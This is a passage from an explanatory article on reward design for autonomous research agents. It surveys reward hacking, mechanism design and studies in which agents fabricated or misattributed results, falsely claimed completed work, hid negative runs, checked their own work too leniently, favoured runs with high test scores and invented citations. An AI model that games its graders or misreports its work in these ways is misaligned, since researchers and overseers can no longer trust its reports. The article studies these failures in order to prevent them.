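# Reward design and incentives for honest autonomous research agents

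## How rewards shape what a research agent reports

An autonomous research agent is an AI system that does several steps of research, such as searching the literature, writing code, running experiments and drafting the paper, without a person directing each step. Most today are a large language model (a program that learned from a great deal of text to produce more of it) connected to tools like web search and a code interpreter. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) defines the term more broadly, to include any such system that picks its own next action within a single stage of research.

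What an agent reports depends partly on its reward, the number that training, selection or grading tries to maximise. Whoever or whatever assigns that number is the judge. Reward design means choosing a reward that favours the behaviour people want, which in research is reliable reporting. Many rewards instead favour volume, polish or agreement with the reader.

### One task, and where it can go wrong

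In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave their agents the typical task of testing a hypothesis on a dataset and writing up the result. One of the hypotheses was that soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The agent receives the data, the hypothesis and an estimand, which is the exact quantity to estimate. In this case, it is the difference between the two groups in the probability of a red card, after adjustment for other factors. The agent then chooses how to clean the data, how to handle missing values, which variables to control for and which statistical model to fit. It submits its code and a report containing an estimate, a confidence interval, a p-value and a verdict on whether the data support the hypothesis.

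Most of those decisions have several defensible answers, and the choice among them can change the conclusion. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this the garden of forking paths. A human team might try two or three analyses. An agent can fit a dozen models in a few minutes and report only the one with the smallest p-value. Every number in its report will be real, but the report will leave out the other eleven models.

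Besides leaving things out, an agent can guess and then write as though it knew, for instance when the documentation does not explain how a variable was coded. It can also invent results. In pilot runs, Bertran and colleagues found confident reports of results that no code had produced, and others in which the agent had recalled the published finding from its training data and never analysed the dataset.

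Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, catalogue failures of this sort by the stage of research at which they appear. In the red-card task, six of their patterns might look like this:

| Stage | Failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | A hypothesis that no result could refute | Counting a difference in either direction as support |
| Literature search | A citation to a source that does not exist | Inventing an earlier study of referee bias |
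| Execution | Code that departs from the described method | Describing an adjustment for player position that the code omits |
| Analysis | A made-up metric or table | Filling in a confidence interval after the model crashed |
| Writing | A concealed negative result | Leaving out the models that showed no effect |
| Self-review | A flaw noted and then ignored | Recording that many skin-tone ratings are missing, and keeping the conclusion |

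Fei and colleagues separate overclaiming, where the agent ran the experiment but its conclusion goes further than the results support, from unsupported claims, where the agent's own files contradict the report or contain nothing to back it. They treat invented evidence, such as a false citation or a number from a run that never happened, as a further group. From here on, fabrication means reporting a source, a result or work that does not exist. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) adds a related fault, misattribution, in which the agent did produce the number but reports it for the wrong experiment, metric or run. For example, it might report an unadjusted estimate as the adjusted one. This difference matters when building a check, because searching the logs for the number would expose a fabricated figure but miss a misattributed one.

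### Rewards and judges

Reinforcement learning is the usual way of turning a reward into behaviour. A language model assigns probabilities to possible outputs, so it can produce many different reports from the same prompt. Over a great many tasks, training samples some of these outputs, scores each one, and adjusts the model's internal parameters to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more probable. If x is the prompt, y the response and r(x, y) its reward, training adjusts the parameters to maximise the expected value of r(x, y), often minus a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The parameters determine the model's policy, its rule for choosing what to do in each situation. The formula does not account for why a response scored well. Suppose that of eight reports on the red-card data, the two with a significant effect get the best marks. Training then favours whatever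 led to those two, which may include an undisclosed search through a dozen statistical models.

The judge can be a program, a person or another model. A program compares the answer with a key or runs a set of tests, and typically gives a reward of 1 if the answer passes and 0 otherwise. This requires ground truth, a correct answer available to the judge. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) note in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* that such answers are often hard to obtain outside easily checked mathematics and code. The program also checks only the end product, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a careful derivation, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*.

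People can judge work that has no answer key, but they are slow, so developers usually ask them to pick the better of two responses, train a second model to predict those choices, and use its predictions as the reward in training. Wang and colleagues warn that this reduces varied human concerns to one number, which an authoritative tone or tidy formatting can raise. The third option is to have a language model grade the work directly, often by scoring it on each item in a rubric, a list of explicit criteria, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes. This is cheap and works on open-ended tasks, but the reward inherits the grading model's biases.

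What the judge can inspect matters at least as much as what kind of judge it is. Fei and colleagues observe that the evidence against most faulty claims is in the agent's own run directory, the folder that holds its code, logs and data. A judge that sees only the finished manuscript can't check its claims against that evidence, so manuscripts that misreport the work can still score well. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that a reward can depend directly only on what the judge observes. If the judge can't observe the truth about referees, the reward can track it only through traces such as data and code.

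Ding and colleagues rank the available checks on a ladder of eight rungs, based on whether passing a check guarantees the claim and how hard the check is to game. The proof assistant, a program that verifies every step of a formal mathematical proof, is at the top. Executable tests come next, then physical experiments or simulators, and checks of cited sources are further down. Expert human judgement is only sixth, because an agent can mislead an expert in ways that don't work on a test, and a model's own opinion is at the bottom. A red-card study falls on several rungs because anyone can re-run the code, but whether the model controlled for the right variables is a matter of judgement.

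### Incentives in training and at run time

A reward can affect an agent through training or through the prompt. Suppose a wrong conclusion loses three points. If developers apply this rule during training, it changes the model's parameters, and the changed behaviour persists even if no one mentions the rule again. If a user instead writes the rule into the prompt, the parameters stay the same, and the rule has an effect only to the extent that the model already adjusts its behaviour to stated stakes. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) allows that a scoring scheme may shape models either because they train on the scores or because they reason about the scores while answering.

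The personas in the study by Bertran and colleagues are a run-time influence of this sort. Depending on the condition, the same model received a neutral prompt, a prompt describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible, or an instruction to look for analyses that supported it. Memory can make run-time influences last longer. Ding and colleagues describe agents that store lessons from earlier tasks and retrieve them for later ones, so a penalty last week can change today's report without retraining. The stored lesson may be outdated by then, or may never have been sound.

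Selection is a simpler case, in which the reward affects what readers see without changing the model or the prompt. If someone generates twenty reports and keeps only the top-scoring one, readers don't see the other nineteen.

### Proxies and reward hacking

Nearly every reward is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. A reviewer's score, for example, stands in for sound research. Even a prompt is a proxy, according to *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), because it carries only part of what the user has in mind. The prompt "write up the effect of skin tone on red cards" presupposes an effect, and an agent can defeat the user's purpose by doing what it literally asks.

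Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy while doing worse on what it stands for. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true one under some base policy, meaning on the system's behaviour before optimisation. This definition helps explain how a sensible-looking reward can be hacked. For example, reviewers' scores may be a fair guide to quality among ordinary papers, but training then moves the agent towards unusual papers, where the correlation can fail.

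*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of the term. It calls a proxy and a true reward hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In its example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the two. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists, even though the proxy still ignores the kitchen. So an incomplete reward can be safe, but this depends on the limited choice of policies. Once every possible policy is allowed, including those that choose at random, Skalse and colleagues prove that two rewards that rank policies differently are unhackable only if one of them is constant. The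 theorem shows that a harmful reversal exists, but not that training will find it.

None of this requires an intention to cheat. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) uses a narrower definition, under which a paper counts as reward hacking if it deceives the verifier into giving a high score to an unsupported result. The broader definition also covers an agent that has merely learned to write confidently because confident prose scores well.

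### Honesty, truth and calibration

A report can be honest without being truthful (that is, true), because honesty only requires that it match what the agent believes or did. Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the one the agent considers most probable given its own picture of the world. In their example of a weather-reporting AI, if the wind gauge has jammed at zero and the system has no sign of the fault, "no wind" is honest but may be false. A true report can also be dishonest, as it would be if an agent wrote "supported" without running the red-card analysis and turned out to be right.

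It is easier to check whether an agent is honest about its work than about its beliefs, because the logs record what it ran. Beliefs leave no comparable record, and it is disputed whether language models have beliefs in the ordinary sense. Judges can, however, compare an agent's stated confidence with how often it is right. An agent is calibrated if the two match, so that about eight of every ten claims it holds at 80 per cent confidence are true. Ten such claims are a weak test, though. If the claims are independent, a perfectly calibrated agent will get seven, eight or nine right only about 77 per cent of the time, and five or fewer about 3 per cent of the time. A calibrated agent can also be uninformative. If 60 per cent of the claims in a field are true, an agent that gives every claim 60 per cent confidence is calibrated but does not help readers tell true claims from false ones.

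An agent may also abstain, which means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know", instead of guessing. Ding and colleagues regard this as a partial form of verification, since it leaves the reviewer fewer unsupported claims to catch. The reward determines the confidence threshold, which is the probability of being right above which answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

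### Choosing payments that favour honesty

Mechanism design is the study of how to choose rules, often payments, that lead self-interested parties to behave as the designer wants, even though each of them knows something the designer does not. It reverses the usual problem in game theory, which is to work out how self-interested parties will behave under given rules.

The standard illustration is the sealed-bid auction that the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. If a painting is worth 100 to you and the best rival bid is 90, bidding 100 wins it for 90, a gain of 10, while bidding 80 loses it. If the best rival bid is 110, bidding 120 wins the painting at a loss of 10. Your bid affects only whether you win, not what you pay, so you cannot do better than to bid your true value, and the auctioneer learns that value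 despite having no way to check it.

A scheme is incentive compatible if no participant can do better than reporting honestly when the others report honestly. Vickrey's auction meets a stricter standard, since honest bidding is best whatever the other bidders do. A research agent's private information includes how many models it tried, which runs failed and how sure it is of the conclusion, and its reward takes the place of the payment. Proper scoring rules apply the same idea to confidence by giving the highest reward on average when an agent states the probability it actually believes.

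Bidders care about money and can work out what serves them. A language model in training may not understand the payment rule, so the argument applies to it only if training moves it towards the policy with the highest reward. Qiu and colleagues assume this when they use a payment scheme as a training reward and treat honest policies as a local optimum. The assumption is a reasonable approximation. Skalse and colleagues describe optimisation as a search that tends towards higher reward but isn't guaranteed to reach the maximum. The search can also reinforce only what the model produces, so a bonus for admitting to the eleven failed models has no effect if no sampled report admits to them.

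Friedl and colleagues point out that two policies may tie for the highest reward, a problem that better optimisation would not remove. They imagine an agent that learns from a human engineer's labels to say whether computer code is correct. If every training label is right, "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would conclude" earn exactly the same reward. The two policies give different answers later, on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to spot. Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method with no preference among equally capable agents may produce the second policy even if the feedback was perfect throughout. If the engineer's mistakes during training follow a pattern that the agent can learn, imitating the engineer earns more reward than saying whether the code is correct. The corresponding risk is that a research agent learns to write whatever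 a careful reviewer would accept, which looks the same as honesty until the reviewer is wrong.

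## Research papers judged by the manuscript alone

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) point out in *The More You Automate, the Less You See* that journals and conferences judge research mainly by the finished paper and only occasionally look at the code. If agents are rewarded the same way, a convincing manuscript earns the reward whether or not the experiments happened as described. Measuring how often agents' papers differ from the work they did requires keeping the agents' files and comparing them with the papers.

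### Follow-up papers checked against the files

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) made that comparison on open scientific problems. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US Department of Energy laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. Some call for a better method, and about half are exploratory, such as finding out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. None of the follow-ups had a published answer to grade against, so the scientists stated the conditions that a good follow-up would have to meet. A language model turned those conditions into detailed rubrics, and the scientists made 112 edits to the task descriptions and rubrics.

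Nine agents attempted all 15 problems and produced 135 submissions, each with a paper, code and logs. The agents had the original paper with its code and data, internet access, and no time limit. When an agent stopped, the researchers relaunched it and had it assess its own work, for up to five rounds. The instructions stated every condition in advance, so ignorance of the rules can't explain any violations. The conditions included rules of conduct, such as a requirement that every number in the paper trace to a log entry.

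Each submission faced three gates:

- Integrity: the paper matches the code and the recorded results, and claims no work that the agent did not do.
- Completeness: the required deliverables are there, for example a plan dated before the evaluation runs, or a training log for every repetition.
- Sufficiency: the work meets the scientist's own conditions for success.

A submission had to satisfy every item in a gate to pass it. None of the 135 submissions passed all three gates, and 114 failed on integrity. Only one was complete, and none fully met the scientist's conditions.

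The most common integrity fault was a mismatch between the paper and its code, found in 90 submissions. Reported numbers contradicted the evidence in 85, and 68 made false claims of completed work. Many submissions had more than one fault. Only two presented results typed directly into the code as if they had been computed, which would be harder to attribute to carelessness. The false claims vary in size, and in the judge's written reasons *Beyond fabrication* found one paper that claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and another that claimed ten repetitions when the agent had run nine.

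OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity gate on 11 of its 15 papers, its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol on 6, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. The other six agents never passed. When Lee and colleagues required only 90 per cent of the items, the three leaders rose to 13, 9 and 9 papers and the other six stayed at zero, so strict grading doesn't explain the gap.

The researchers read the full records of 64 randomly chosen runs to see where the work went wrong. They say they drew these from 105 submissions, although their results cover 135. In 58 of the 64, the agent checked its own work too leniently, either by taking a limited check as proof that it had done everything or by accepting a result despite evidence against it. For example, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then based its completion check on the schedule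 instead of the plan, so the check showed 41 of 41 scheduled runs complete even though four planned runs had never started.

In 34 of the runs, the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement, then reported the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution instead of fixing it. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about two AI-written papers, describes the same behaviour. Expert reviewers rejected both papers, and many of the flaws they raised had already been found in the agents' own reviews. The agents had responded to those reviews by adding caveats.

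Lee and colleagues measured behaviour but did not vary any reward, so their results can't show which part of training produced these habits, or whether a reward produced them at all. Limited skill is a serious rival explanation, because an agent that loses track of its own runs will misreport them whatever its developers rewarded.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

*Beyond fabrication* checked individual numbers in the same submissions, which shows more clearly what the faults are. Two annotators, both members of the research team, labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers. After they excluded numbers that were only settings, 211 claims remained, and 53 of these lacked proper support. In 47 of the 53, the number was misattributed, meaning that the value was in the agent's files but belonged to something else. After a correction for how the team drew the sample, misattribution accounts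 for about four in five of the unsupported numbers.

One paper reported a standard deviation as an error rate. Another reported the score of the baseline (the older method used for comparison) as the score of the new method. The remaining six numbers had no source in the files, but they may not be invented, since an agent can compute a value without saving it or quote one from earlier literature.

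A plain search of the files for each reported number accepted 87 to 95 per cent of the unsupported claims. *Beyond fabrication* therefore built a checker that compares the words around a number in the paper with the label on the matching entry in the results files. It also tries up to ten slightly altered values, such as 0.4573 for 0.4583, and certifies the number only if the true value matches better than all of them. Of the 85 claims it certified, 78 were sound. But it certifies only about a quarter of all claims, and in the held-out sample 19 of the 31 it left uncertified had a proper source.

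Given that last figure, a reward that used such a checker to penalize every uncertified number would penalize sound numbers more often than faulty ones. The agent also writes the results files, so a bonus for certified numbers could teach it either to label entries clearly or to make them match whatever the paper says.

*Beyond fabrication* attributes the errors to poor record-keeping and proposes generating reports directly from the results files so that nobody retypes a number. That explanation is plausible, though a real number in the wrong place can still make the agent's method look better than it is. Careless errors should hurt the method about as often as they help it, so counting the errors in each direction would be one way to distinguish carelessness from the influence of a reward.

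### A judge that was also a contestant

GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and the top-scoring agent in *Into the Unknown*. Language models can recognise and prefer their own output, so its lead needs some supporting evidence besides its own scores.

Lee and colleagues picked Astra as the judge because it was the more consistent of two candidates. When it graded the same 52 submissions four times, it gave 86.5 per cent of them the same overall grade all four times, against 57.7 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. A consistent judge can still be biased. Lee and colleagues also had the original scientists read three anonymous follow-ups each. The judge's assessments matched all 41 of the scientists' criticisms on whether a paper had met its goal, and 83 per cent of the weaknesses that the rubrics covered. This check included no papers by Astra, and because it starts from faults that the scientists had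 already found, it can't show how often the judge flags faults that aren't there.

*Beyond fabrication* provides two more independent comparisons. In the first, Claude Opus 5.5 regraded 30 submissions with the official rubric and passed 12 on integrity, compared with Astra's 6. Both judges ranked OpenAI's agents first, Anthropic's second and the open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) last. Opus was most lenient towards agents from Anthropic, its developer, but with so few papers the difference could be chance. The second comparison uses the checker, which involves no language model and so avoids this possible bias.

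| Agent | Integrity gate passed, of 15 | Integrity items passed | Numbers certified by the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 97.8% | 75.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 88.7% | 62.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90.4% | 13.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 66.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65.3% | 8.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 64.6% | 8.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 59.5% | 11.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57.4% | 17.3% |
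| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54.4% | 16.7% |

The last column probably exaggerates the gap. In the labelled samples, the checker recognised just over a third of the traceable numbers, so it is unlikely to have certified three-quarters of Astra's unless Astra's files were easier for it to read than most. It also covered only four of Astra's papers. Still, two other methods ranked OpenAI's agents highest, so Astra's lead is unlikely to be due only to a judge favouring itself. The figure of 114 failures is less certain. A more lenient judge would lower it, though most of the submissions would probably still fail.

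Claude Opus 5.5 stands out because it passed 90 per cent of the integrity items, yet the checker could certify only 14 per cent of its numbers. The official rubric averages only 2.4 items per paper on whether numbers can be traced, so the judge examines a few headline figures. *Beyond fabrication* hypothesises that Opus 5.5 gets those right while the rest of its numbers are no easier to trace than those of weaker agents. The checker may also handle the wording of Opus 5.5's files poorly.

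### Two research systems tested with planted data

Luo and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of a reward. They tested Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that use language models to take a project from an idea to a written paper. They invented a puzzle so that the systems could not rely on remembered results. In the puzzle, a program must learn a hidden rule that accepts or rejects strings of coloured shapes. They then set up four temptations.

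| Fault they looked for | What they planted | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy benchmarks | Twenty datasets of increasing difficulty under random names, each with a "best earlier score" | Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82% of its selections. AI Scientist v2 took 47% of its choices from the easiest tier, against 18% without the scores |
| Peeking at the test data | Wrong labels on 20% or 30% of the data, which limits an honest test score to about 80% or 70% | No peeking, but some runs cut down the dataset or made up a new one, and some papers did not say so |
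| Reporting the more flattering metric | Two equally valid metrics, with errors in the test data that lowered one of them more | No sign of it. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which metric the prompt listed first |
| Reporting the luckiest run | Five finished runs, with the test scores reversed so that the worst run had the best one | Both systems moved towards the runs with high test scores |

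The last test is the most directly relevant to reward design. Machine-learning researchers usually divide their data into a training part for fitting the model, a validation part for choosing between versions, and a test part that they use once, at the end. If they try many versions on the test data and report the best score, that score is partly luck. Both systems have an internal reward, a grading step that decides which run to develop or report, and in both this step receives the test results.

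Luo and colleagues showed the grader five runs in which training, validation and test scores all gave the same ranking. AI Scientist v2 chose the best run in 82 per cent of 200 trials and never chose the worst. When they reversed only the test scores, it chose the run with the worst training and validation scores 49 per cent of the time. Agent Laboratory also chose that run more often, but its rate rose only from 1 to 10 per cent. Since nothing else had changed, the reward's sensitivity to test scores must have caused the shift. The reversed runs are artificial, because real projects seldom produce a run that is worst on validation and best on test. The experiment shows that the reward favours runs with high test scores, but it doesn't measure how much this inflates the results in an ordinary paper.

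They also measured how many faults a reviewer would catch from the manuscript alone. For each of the four faults, they assembled 200 projects, half of them faulty, and planted faults by hand where too few had occurred naturally. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 Google model, judged 51 per cent of projects correctly from the paper alone, which is about chance. With the logs and code, it judged 74 per cent correctly but still wrongly flagged 30 per cent of the sound projects.

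Newer models are far better at finding errors in papers. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested automated error detection on policy evaluation papers. The share of errors found rose from about 30 per cent with the first reasoning models to 99 per cent in July 2026, on papers with a single error each. The near-chance result of 2025 is therefore a poor guide to how well current reviewers find errors that are visible in the text. Selective reporting is often not visible there, because a paper that reports one model out of twelve can be consistent and may contain nothing that would reveal the omission, even to a perfect reader.

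Nihar Shah, one of the three researchers, presented the tests at a research integrity conference in Vancouver in May 2026. The developers did not dispute them. According to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, which relays a report in *Science*, Agent Laboratory's co-developer Samuel Schmidgall called the core findings "worth taking seriously" and added that such systems carry plenty of disclaimers about the need for human oversight at every stage. Jeff Clune, who worked on the AI Scientist, said that he and his colleagues do not advocate publishing the output as it stands. NDTV also reports Shah saying that the agents fabricated results when experiments went badly. The paper supports a narrower claim, that the systems sometimes used made-up or reduced datasets without disclosing it.

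The developers' answer leaves the checking to the human user, who may have reasons of their own to skip it.

### Why volume pays

Agents have made writing the manuscript the easy part of research. Barnett and Spick (2026), in *Research integrity is locked into an arms race with agentic AI slop*, say that writing a plausible new paper now takes 30 minutes. If each accepted paper earns credit and a rejection carries no penalty, the best strategy is often to write more papers and check fewer of them.

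If careful checking raises the time per paper from half an hour to ten hours, an author can submit either 80 unchecked papers or 4 checked ones in a 40-hour week. Agents4Science, a conference for AI-led research held in October 2025, accepted 48 of 314 papers, or about 15 per cent, as Science News reports in *A conference just tested AI agents’ ability to do science*. At that rate, the 80 unchecked papers would yield 12 acceptances, while the 4 checked ones would yield at most 4. Real unchecked papers may do worse than 15 per cent, but their rate would have to fall below 5 per cent before the checked papers could yield more acceptances.

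If an extra unchecked paper has a 15 per cent chance of acceptance, submitting it brings a loss on average once the penalty for rejection exceeds 0.15/0.85, or about 18 per cent, of the value of an acceptance. At present, reviewers bear most of the burden of rejected papers. Semafor describes a large repository of papers awaiting peer review as "overwhelmed" with submissions since language models became common. Reviewers with more papers to read have less time for each, which makes an unchecked paper safer to submit.

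### Paying for one task out of two

In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a general account of what happens when an employer can measure only part of a job, which they called a multitask principal–agent problem. A familiar example is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. The teacher has good reason to drill for the test and spend less time on curiosity or clear speech, which the test doesn't measure. Teaching may then get worse even if the teacher works as hard as before or harder.

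In a research agent, the measured task is writing and the unmeasured one is checking. A simple version of the model shows how a reward for the first can crowd out the second. Let w be the effort that goes into writing and v the effort that goes into checking, and suppose the agent maximises

αw + βv − ½(w² + v²) − γwv.

Here α is the reward for writing. β is whatever inclination to check exists without payment, perhaps from earlier training or from an instruction in the prompt. The other terms are the cost of effort, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the tasks compete. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

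w = (α − γβ)/(1 − γ²) and v = (β − γα)/(1 − γ²).

α has a minus sign in the second formula, so a higher reward for writing reduces checking. With γ = 0.5 and α = β = 1, the agent puts two-thirds of a unit into each task. If the designer doubles α to 2, writing rises to 2 units and checking falls to zero, even though β is unchanged.

This argument depends on γ being positive. If checking improved the manuscript in ways that the judge could see, γ could be negative, and rewarding manuscripts would also increase checking. For example, an agent that spots two contradictory tables in its own draft will get a better review for fixing them. But a judge who never opens the files won't reward an agent for making sure that a number came from the right run. Taking a number from the wrong run is the kind of error that *Beyond fabrication* found most often among unsupported numbers. Opus 5.5's record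 would also fit a positive γ if the model is careful only with the figures that judges look at.

For a language model, though, a lack of time while writing is a weak explanation for skipped checks. The agents in *Into the Unknown* had no deadline, and GPT-5.6 Sol typically ended its runs after about three hours. When Lee and colleagues compared an agent's longer runs with its shorter ones, they found no sign that the longer ones were better. Training is a more likely explanation. If checking never raised the score, training would not have reinforced it, and if the developers also penalised long outputs, training may have made checking less common.

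Some of Holmström and Milgrom's remedies fit research agents better than others. They showed that when the unmeasured task is essential, and the worker will do some of it unpaid, a fixed wage can work better than any bonus for the measured task. A model learns nothing from a fixed reward, so the nearest equivalent is to leave manuscript scores out of training. They also suggested giving easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another. For research agents, this would mean a separate checker whose reward doesn't depend on the paper's success. A designer can also try to measure the neglected task, for instance by running the submitted code or checking that the references exist.

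### Keeping the best of a hundred drafts

Selection alone can inflate a paper's apparent quality. Suppose an agent writes 100 drafts, a reviewer scores them, and the user submits the top-scoring one. Let each draft's quality q and the reviewer's error e be independent draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and let the score be s = q + e.

Scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is 2.51 on average, so the winning score should be about 2.51 × 1.41, or 3.5. Quality and reviewer error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so the winner's expected quality is only half its score, about 1.8, and the rest is reviewer error.

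| Drafts | Expected top score | Expected quality of that draft | Expected quality of the truly best draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

In this example selection improves the paper, since a quality of 1.8 is higher than that of about 96 per cent of all drafts. But a reader who sees only the chosen paper, with its score of 3.5, and doesn't know about the other 99 drafts will think it is about twice as far above average as it is. The overstatement grows with the number of drafts, and an agent can produce drafts with very little effort.

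Worse reviewing widens the gap. In general the expected quality of a draft with score s is

s × σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_e²),

where σ_q and σ_e are the standard deviations of quality and error. If overloaded reviewers make errors twice as large (σ_e = 2), the top score of 100 rises to 5.6, while the winner's expected quality drops to 1.1.

Selecting the top-scored draft can also give a worse paper than picking a draft at random. This requires error to be negatively correlated with quality, as it might be if the drafts with the most flaws are also the ones whose flaws are hardest to spot. If σ_e stays at 2 and the correlation is −0.6, the top-scored draft has an expected quality of about −0.3, which is below average.

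A fresh review of the winning draft would correct the overstatement if the second reviewer's errors were independent of the first's. The expected second score would then be 1.8, the same as the draft's expected quality. Machine-learning researchers save their test data for one final use for the same reason, and the graders in Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2 defeat that purpose by looking at test scores while they choose. The second reviewer has to be different from the first, because two copies of one language model tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the expected second score is about 3.2, which would appear to confirm the first.

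## Invented citations and rewards that count sources

Most of the faults in the last section show up only in the agent's files, but anyone can check whether a cited source exists, though reviewers often don't. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites an audit that found nearly 300 published papers, most of them from 2025, with at least one invented reference. It also cites a test in which 13 language models made up between 14 and 95 per cent of their references.

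The usual explanation is that the model doesn't know a suitable source, so it produces the most plausible substitute. *GhostCite* (2026) found a pattern that fits this. Of the references that models generated with a date of 2000, 28 per cent were fabricated, compared with 99 per cent of those dated 2025, a year their training data barely covered. The references that recurred most often across repeated runs were to famous papers.

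Inability explains why a model has no real source to give, but not why it invents one. Grading that gives no credit for "I don't know" may be part of the reason. Training may also have rewarded answers for looking well sourced. If the judge never looks a source up, an invented one gets the same reward as a real one, and citing it is reward hacking.

Naboulsi (2026) tested this second explanation in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, a self-funded preprint. He publicly registered his hypotheses and analysis plan before querying any model.

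### Separating inability from incentive

Naboulsi wrote 900 questions about US federal case law, academic literature and medicine. Each field has 100 questions of each type:

- Known-real questions call for prominent work, such as academic papers with at least 1,000 citations.
- Obscure-but-real questions call for work that exists but has only 2 to 49 citations, so the model is unlikely to have memorised it.
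- Unanswerable questions concern work that does not exist, so any source the model offers is a fabrication.

A model is about equally unable to name the right source for an obscure question and for an unanswerable one. If inability alone caused fabrication, the model should fabricate about equally often on both. Naboulsi reasoned that an incentive to look well sourced would have the most effect on obscure questions, where a source exists and the pressure to invent one is strongest, so he predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most on those questions.

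Post-training is everything developers do to a base model, which has only learned to predict text. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. Preference optimisation then shifts the model towards the kinds of answers judges preferred, and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks often follows as the last stage. Naboulsi compared published checkpoints, or saved versions, from each stage of three model families with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The 12 checkpoints answered every question under four prompts, giving 43,200 answers. An answer counted as fabricated if it contained at least one fabricated citation, and as clean if it contained no citations.

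### A broad rise instead of a targeted one

On the obscure questions, the estimated fabrication rate rose from 4.8 per cent in base models to 56.7 per cent at the final stage. But it also rose on the other questions, and Naboulsi's prediction failed. Each stage of post-training multiplied the odds of a fabricated citation by about 2.4. The extra multiplier for obscure questions was 1.09 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.98 to 1.21), which is consistent with no extra rise.

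With 12 checkpoints, Naboulsi's study had only a 73 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size he had registered. He added three more, including a base model and a post-trained model from the Qwen family with 72 billion parameters, which raised the chance to 83 per cent. The extra multiplier was then 0.93, so if anything the rise was slightly less steep on obscure questions. Naboulsi reports this as evidence against a targeted effect, as he had committed to do before collecting the new data.

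The null result is strong evidence against the idea that models learned to fabricate selectively, on questions where the incentive to do so is strongest. It is weaker evidence against the idea that a simple reward for citing sources caused the fabrication. A judge who never looks sources up rewards an invented source equally on every question, which would produce a broad rise in fabrication. Several other causes would also produce a broad rise, and the study relied mainly on the obscure questions to tell the causes apart.

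The size of the rise also needs careful interpretation, because base models rarely cite anything. The last column below shows the share of answers with any citation that contain a fabricated one, calculated from Naboulsi's counts.

| Model family | Answers with any citation, base to final | Answers with a fabricated citation, base to final | Fabricated share of the answers that cite |
|---|---|---|---|
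| OLMo 2, 13B | 5% to 76% | 3% to 49% | 62% to 63% |
| Tülu 3, 8B | 21% to 80% | 9% to 53% | 44% to 65% |
| Tülu 3, 70B | 19% to 84% | 9% to 41% | 48% to 48% |

In two of the three families, answers with citations were about as likely to contain a fabrication before post-training as after it. The comparison is rough because base models may cite on a different mix of questions, but it suggests that post-training mainly made these models cite more often, and that their citations were unreliable both before and after.

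Most of the rise came during supervised fine-tuning. The odds of fabrication were 10 times those of base models after that stage and 17 times after preference optimisation, and the final stage added nothing. Rewards may still be part of the explanation even though supervised fine-tuning has no reward of its own, because the example answers often come from other models that were trained with rewards, and these answers can pass on bad habits. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa et al., 2026) reports that models picked up reward hacking when as little as 1 per cent of the fine-tuning examples contained it, and that later reinforcement learning amplified it. That study used a test environment built for studying reward hacking, not citations. The fine-tuning data for Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 are public, so researchers could search them for invented references.

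### What happens when the prompt asks for sources

Naboulsi's clearest result comes from varying the prompt given to the same model. One prompt contained only the question, and another added a request for at least two academic citations in a standard format.

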